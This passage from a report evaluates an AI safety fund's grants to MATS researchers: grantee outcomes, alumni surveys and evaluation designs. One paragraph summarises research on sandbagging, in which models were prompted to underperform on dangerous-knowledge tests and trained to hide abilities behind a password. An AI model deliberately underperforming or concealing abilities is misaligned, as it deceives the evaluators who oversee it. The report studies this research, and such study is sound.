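The fund didn't publish a figure for the higher standard, and it still supported mechanistic interpretability work. Of the ten grants for continuing MATS work dated January to April 2024, four mention it. But even cheap projects could be borderline. One such case from 2024 was a $6,000 request from someone with a full-time industry job, who would spend weekends replacing parts of an interpretability tool with readable computer programs. This applicant, too, had published in major venues.

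### Can anyone foresee who will do well?

All of these decisions required managers to tell promising researchers from less promising ones. Lawrence Chan, an alignment researcher who served as a guest manager at the fund in the second period, argued in *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* that this is hard even for experienced people. Applications contain little information, and reviewers read them quickly. Reviewers for Berkeley's PhD program in AI are supposed to spend about ten minutes on each application in the first round. Grades and publications are weak signs of research ability, and applications reveal little about a person's judgement of what to work on. Chan knew people who had given up on AI safety after MATS rejected them, and thought that most people took such rejections too seriously.

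Chan's own career is one of the examples. OpenAI twice rejected Chan for an internship without an interview, and a workshop organiser said that Chan was probably not good enough at mathematics to contribute. Beth Barnes, one of the seven mentors in the second round of MATS, had hoped to extend a fixed-term role at an AI lab, but the lab instead offered a very junior job as an operations assistant. These stories show that early judgements can be badly wrong, but not how often, because Chan collected them from people who had succeeded.

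Chan also published figures from a senior researcher who had rated the promise of 60 junior AI safety researchers on a ten-point scale. The average rating later changed by only 0.05 points, so the first ratings had not been too generous or too harsh overall. But individual ratings changed more, with a standard deviation of 1.37 points. If the changes followed a bell curve, about a third of the juniors moved by more than 1.4 points, and about one in seven by more than 2. The two who did best had first been rated "somewhat above average" and "below average".

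The fund's scale from −5 to +5 also spans ten points, and its bar moved by 0.9 between 2022 and August 2023. If its managers were about as accurate as Chan's senior researcher, many scholars near the bar could have landed on either side of it by chance. The comparison is rough because the fund scored whole projects rather than people and averaged several managers' opinions. Averaging removes some of the error, but less if the managers all rely on the same referee. Chan's figures may also understate the error, because they come from one person looking back, and someone who knows how a career turned out may remember their first impression as more accurate than it was.

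Scholars were probably easier to judge than most newcomers. Chan considers performance in a research job better evidence than an application or a first meeting, and by the end of MATS a mentor had watched the scholar work for weeks. That helps explain why Larsen gave so much weight to references. A mentor's reference would have helped less with close decisions between scholars, since they had all been through the same program and most could provide one.

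## Did the grants produce alignment researchers?

The fund never published a systematic answer. In 2023, a reader of the fund's payout report asked how many people with upskilling grants were doing useful work several years later. A fund manager replied that there was no public data, but informal internal checks suggested the grants were often useful. The fund was working on retrospective evaluations, with outside groups where possible to reduce bias, and the manager hoped to share figures within a few months. The manager also thought the fund had been making such grants for only a year or two, until another reader pointed to one from early 2019, which meant some recipients had already had four years to show results.

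The fund does not seem to have published the evaluations before it closed, and its payout reports contain only brief notes on how a few grants turned out. Gabriel Mukobi, whom the managers had rated above the median MATS graduate, produced several publications and got into four of the six PhD programs he applied to. He also finished early enough to need less money. Joseph Bloom, the decision transformer researcher, found further funding, and Anthropic mentioned his work in one of its research updates.

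Jessica Rumbelow's interpretability startup, Leap Laboratories, grew out of MATS. During the program, she and Matthew Watkins discovered that certain strings, such as "SolidGoldMagikarp", made language models behave strangely. Bergal and colleagues write in the 2023 report that Matthew Gray, a guest fund manager, recommended $195,000 for Leap, mainly because of that work. That is more than any of the 22 follow-on grants. MATS still named Leap among its alumni's startups when it invited applications for summer 2026.

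### The sparse autoencoder grants

The fund's boldest claim of success concerns Hoagy Cunningham and Logan Smith, who used sparse autoencoders to study language models. A model's activations are hard to interpret because a single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each activation as a mixture of a few items, called features, from a long list. Researchers hope that each feature will match one recognisable idea. If *x* is the original activation, *x̂* is the version rebuilt from the features, and *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on are the strengths of the features, training minimises:

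‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + α(|*f*₁| + |*f*₂| + …)

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises using many features at once, and the researchers choose α to balance the two.

Cunningham, Smith and three co-authors posted *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* in September 2023. Anthropic published similar work about three weeks later. In 2024, Anthropic released Golden Gate Claude, a version of its chatbot that kept talking about the Golden Gate Bridge because researchers had amplified one feature in the model. Linchuan Zhang, who wrote this part of the second payout report, counted Anthropic's and independent researchers' work on sparse autoencoders among the most meaningful advances in AI safety in 2023.

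A senior figure in technical AI safety, who did not work at Anthropic, read a draft and strongly objected that Anthropic's work was much more valuable, because it gave other researchers enough evidence to build on, while the independent results were inconclusive. Zhang and colleagues printed the objection. Zhang found it plausible but not overwhelmingly convincing, and admitted lacking the expertise to settle it.

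Even in Zhang's view, the grants probably didn't bring the technique to the field much sooner, because Anthropic was about to publish anyway. They may have mattered more for the researchers themselves. Zhang believed that Anthropic later hired some of the independent researchers whose work on sparse autoencoders the fund had supported.

It is also hard to say which grant paid for the discovery. The fund had given Smith $40,000 every six months for two years. The grant descriptions first cover language model tools for alignment researchers, then how an AI system's values form during training, and don't mention sparse autoencoders until October 2023. Cunningham's grant of $35,923 was partly for drafting a paper by the end of MATS, but the fund dates it to October 2023, a month after the paper appeared, so some of that money may have arrived after the work was done.

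### Following the earliest grantees

These cases are known because they went well. A fairer sample is all nine people whom the fund named in its first-period list as continuing MATS work. They shared six grants worth $413,480 and have had the longest time to show results.

Three of them received another grant within about 14 months. Nicky Pochinkov got $71,695 for a year's research on whether a language model's abilities can be separated. In 2024 he and Nandi Schoots published a paper on removing a chosen ability by deleting selected neurons. David Udell got $80,000 for a year of full-time alignment research. Quentin Feuillade-Montixi got $43,159 for six months of work on "model psychology" and evaluations. MATS later listed him at Seldon Labs, which supports AI security startups.

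Jeremy Gillen, whose grant was for alignment problems in reinforcement learning, wrote a report with Peter Barnett in January 2024. They argued that training powerful AI would end in catastrophe by default unless the field made fundamental advances. Matt MacDermott had a three-month grant for theoretical work on AI agents. He was the lead author of *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), which proposes a formal measure of how well a goal can explain a system's behaviour.

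The other four are the team that Thomas Larsen funded to extend "Discovering Latent Knowledge", despite his doubts about the method. They went on to work as Cadenza Labs. In 2024 Walter Laurito and Kaarel Hänni published *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* with three others. It addresses a known weakness of the original detector, which can pick up on a conspicuous but irrelevant feature of the text instead of the truth. They reduced the problem by grouping similar activations and normalising each group before training the detector, but acknowledged that their method couldn't distinguish what a model knows from what it is simulating. In 2025 Laurito also co-wrote *Liars' Bench*, a set of tests for lie detectors. Kay Kozaronek and Georgios Kaklamanos did not co-write either paper, though this doesn't mean that they left the field.

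At least seven of the nine were still doing alignment research about a year after their grants began, which is a good rate for people who were mostly unproven. But a year is a short time in a research career, and for Udell and Feuillade-Montixi, the main evidence is that the fund paid them again. The sample also leaves out an anonymous grantee who received $48,000.

Teunis van der Weij is one of the clearer successes of the second period. In April 2024 the fund gave van der Weij $30,458 for four months in the MATS extension, to study "sandbagging", in which an AI system deliberately does worse on a test than it could. Two months later, van der Weij and four co-authors published *AI Sandbagging*. They prompted leading models to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge while still doing well on harmless ones. They also trained models to hide an ability unless the user supplied a password.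 Two of the co-authors, Felix Hofstätter and Francis Rhys Ward, had also received grants from the fund.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, a paper by researchers from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, also has a lead author named van der Weij. It gives a mathematical account of why some traits spread while a model learns from rewards. The lead author is very likely the same van der Weij, since the surname is uncommon and the subject is related.

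### What the alumni say

MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four cohorts in early to mid 2024, and 72 of them (46%) replied. Of those, 49% were working or interning in AI alignment or the related field of AI control, and 29% were doing alignment research independently. One person (1.4%) worked on AI capabilities, which means making AI systems more powerful. Since joining the program, 68% had published alignment research, most commonly as a post on the forum LessWrong.

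The low response rate could bias the results a lot, because people who have left a field have less reason to answer its surveys. The table shows what share of all alumni would be working in alignment, including internships and independent research, under different assumptions about those who didn't reply.

| Alumni who didn't reply | Share of all alumni in alignment |
|---|---|
| None work in alignment | 36% |
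| Half as likely as respondents to work in it | 57% |
| As likely as respondents | 78% |
| All work in alignment | 90% |

The independent researchers matter most for judging the fund because it was one of their few possible sources of funding. Their numbers show that people wanted to stay in the field, but not that it had long-term positions for them. One respondent had been applying for safety jobs for years and found living on short-term grants too stressful. Another called independent research "incredibly grueling and lonesome".

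MATS's more recent figures are higher. MATS told applicants for summer 2026 that about 80% of its alumni worked directly in AI safety or security and around 10% had co-founded safety startups, including Apollo Research. In a later call for applicants, it gave the same percentages for alumni who finished before 2025, and counted more than 200 papers with over 12,300 citations. Both are recruitment notices, and "safety or security" covers more than alignment. Still, if 80% is accurate for the older cohorts, most of those scholars stayed in the wider field for well over a year.

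MATS surveyed its alumni again in 2025 and got 123 replies. Its web analysis of the results doesn't provide a reliable employment rate, because the range in the summary contradicts the table. MATS sensibly warns that the respondents were mostly engaged and successful alumni, so their answers indicate the upper limit of the program's impact.

### Does a job at an AI company count?

MATS generally counts safety work at the leading AI companies as alignment, because that is how the alumni in those jobs described themselves. Its count of capabilities jobs is less certain. It first reported 7%, then corrected this to 1.4% after removing people who had finished the program too late or answered too late. Including the two late answers from the right cohorts would raise the figure to 4.1%, but MATS considers this misleading because it also left out other late answers.

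The 2024 survey implies that about 35 alumni had jobs in alignment for every one in capabilities. In MATS's later career data, the ratio was only about eight to one.

Some donors would count even the safety jobs against the fund. In 2023 a reader told the fund's managers about holding back a donation of $300,000 to $400,000 for fear that AI safety work was helping to advance AI capabilities. Zhang couldn't promise that donating would do more good than harm. He thought, without being very sure, that safety jobs at the big companies were good for the world, but he was fairly strongly against taking other jobs there. He also admitted that the fund hadn't kept good track of grants that did harm.

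Lawrence Chan, then a guest manager, replied that the fund probably kept people out of these companies. Chan knew of people interviewing for capabilities teams at Anthropic because they wanted some job security and work close to safety, and suspected that a grant would make many promising applicants less likely to join such a company. On that view, a scholar who spends six months as an independent researcher and then joins Anthropic's safety team is a success for MATS and for Zhang, though the reader who withheld the donation might call the same career a failure.

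### What did the program cause?

In 2026, Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, examined 17 of the field's training programs, including MATS. None had published a comparison with similar people who didn't take part. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims. Thomas-Walters considered MATS one of the most transparent of the 17, but its evidence about the program's effect still came from asking alumni what they thought.

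Thomas-Walters proposed two questions for judging whether a graduate who gets a safety job is an addition to the field. Would the graduate have found such a job without the program? And would the employer otherwise have hired someone equally good? If the answer to either is yes, the program may only have changed who holds the job.

On the first test, the 2024 survey gives mixed evidence. Of the respondents, 78% said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" wouldn't have happened without MATS, but this is hard to interpret because it combines a weak answer with a stronger one. In addition, 30% said they would have taken part without any stipend. Thomas-Walters argued that people this motivated were the most likely to enter the field anyway, so MATS might be measuring how well it selects people rather than how much it helps them. But someone willing to work unpaid may still need a mentor,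 and 72% of alumni called mentorship the most valuable part of the program or a significant part of its value. The 30% figure counts more directly against the fund's follow-on grants, which were mostly stipends, though working unpaid for two months is much easier than doing so for another six.

In a 2023 survey, Open Philanthropy asked 329 people who worked or seemed likely to work on global catastrophic risks for the four biggest influences on their careers, without suggesting any answers. Only six named MATS, while 82 named a university group and 66 named 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation. Bergal (2026), in *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, uses the survey to argue that programs like these generally have a large effect. MATS was young and small at the time, and many respondents had other specialties, so the low number is only weak evidence against it. But the number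 fits the idea that most scholars had already chosen the field before they applied.

Bergal also describes Marius Hobbhahn, whose grants from the fund came before MATS. Hobbhahn used the money to begin safety research on the side in 2022, paused a PhD to join MATS in early 2023, and then founded Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. Hobbhahn says Apollo wouldn't exist without MATS. If that is right, this one career could outweigh many disappointing ones, but Hobbhahn's own account is hard to check.

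The second test depends on what employers lack. If they are short of senior people who can supervise, another capable junior may just take a job that an equally capable one would have filled. In late 2025 MATS interviewed people at safety organisations, funders and AI companies about what they looked for in candidates, but it describes the result as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. Data on how long vacancies stayed open, or on who came second for each job, would be more useful.

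Ryan Kidd of MATS answered that the program's main aim was to get talented people into safety work as fast as possible, and that MATS didn't need to be the only reason anyone was hired. Kidd had earlier argued that training a researcher takes a long time and often requires an apprenticeship with one of a few mentors. The aim is reasonable, but if MATS brings a researcher into the field six months early, it has added six months of work rather than a whole career. In the 2024 survey, 10% of alumni said the program had sped up a publication by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months.

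Kidd also said that Coefficient Giving, the program's main funder, had done several detailed evaluations of MATS but hadn't published them. These may well be better than any public evaluation, and the funder's continued support suggests that it liked what it found. But outsiders can't examine the methods, and the funder was judging its own grants. Kidd agreed that a capable independent team would be better, but doubted that enough people had the necessary expertise in AI safety.

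### Applicants on either side of the cutoff

Thomas-Walters suggested a study that MATS could run with records it already has. Programs like MATS reject many good applicants, and those who just miss a place are probably much like those who just get one. The study would compare how many people in each group were working full-time on AI safety 18 months later. A large gap would suggest that the program made a difference. This is called a regression discontinuity design, because it tests for a jump in outcomes at the cutoff score. Public career profiles and publication lists could supply most of the data, although past applicants might have to consent to the use of their scores.

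The difficulty is finding enough people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of people just above the cutoff end up in safety work and 40% of those just below it do. A simple comparison would need about 95 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual standard of statistical significance, and nearly 400 in each group if the gap were 10 percentage points. A true discontinuity design would need even more, because it must also estimate how outcomes change with the score. MATS had 31 scholars in summer 2022 and 60 in summer 2023, and only some of them were close to the cutoff. Thomas-Walters therefore recommended combining data from several programs, which would make it harder to tell how well any one program worked.

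In those years MATS didn't have a single cutoff either, because each mentor chose their own scholars. According to MATS, it centralised application review only for the summer 2026 cohort, and mentors still made the final rankings. A study of the early cohorts would have to compare applicants each mentor narrowly accepted with those the same mentor narrowly rejected.

Critics also pointed out that a program's best few participants may produce most of its value, and that those participants are never near the cutoff. Thomas-Walters replied that these participants were the most likely to succeed without help. That may often be true, but Hobbhahn's account of Apollo is a possible exception, which this design could not detect.

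Kidd opposed a stricter test, in which MATS would choose at random among its best applicants. Mentors volunteer their time and want to pick their own scholars, and Kidd thought that with advanced AI perhaps only a few years away, the test wasn't worth weakening even one cohort. Thomas-Walters answered that this was a reason to study past applicants, since that wouldn't require changing the selection process.

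None of these studies of MATS would measure what the fund's follow-on grants achieved. A survey of all alumni mixes scholars who received a grant with those who found a job, returned to a PhD or got money elsewhere, and the grantees had all already benefited from the program. To isolate the grants' effect, researchers would have to compare scholars the fund supported with scholars from the same cohorts whom it narrowly rejected. The fund's scores would make that possible, particularly around November 2022, when it raised its bar for funding.
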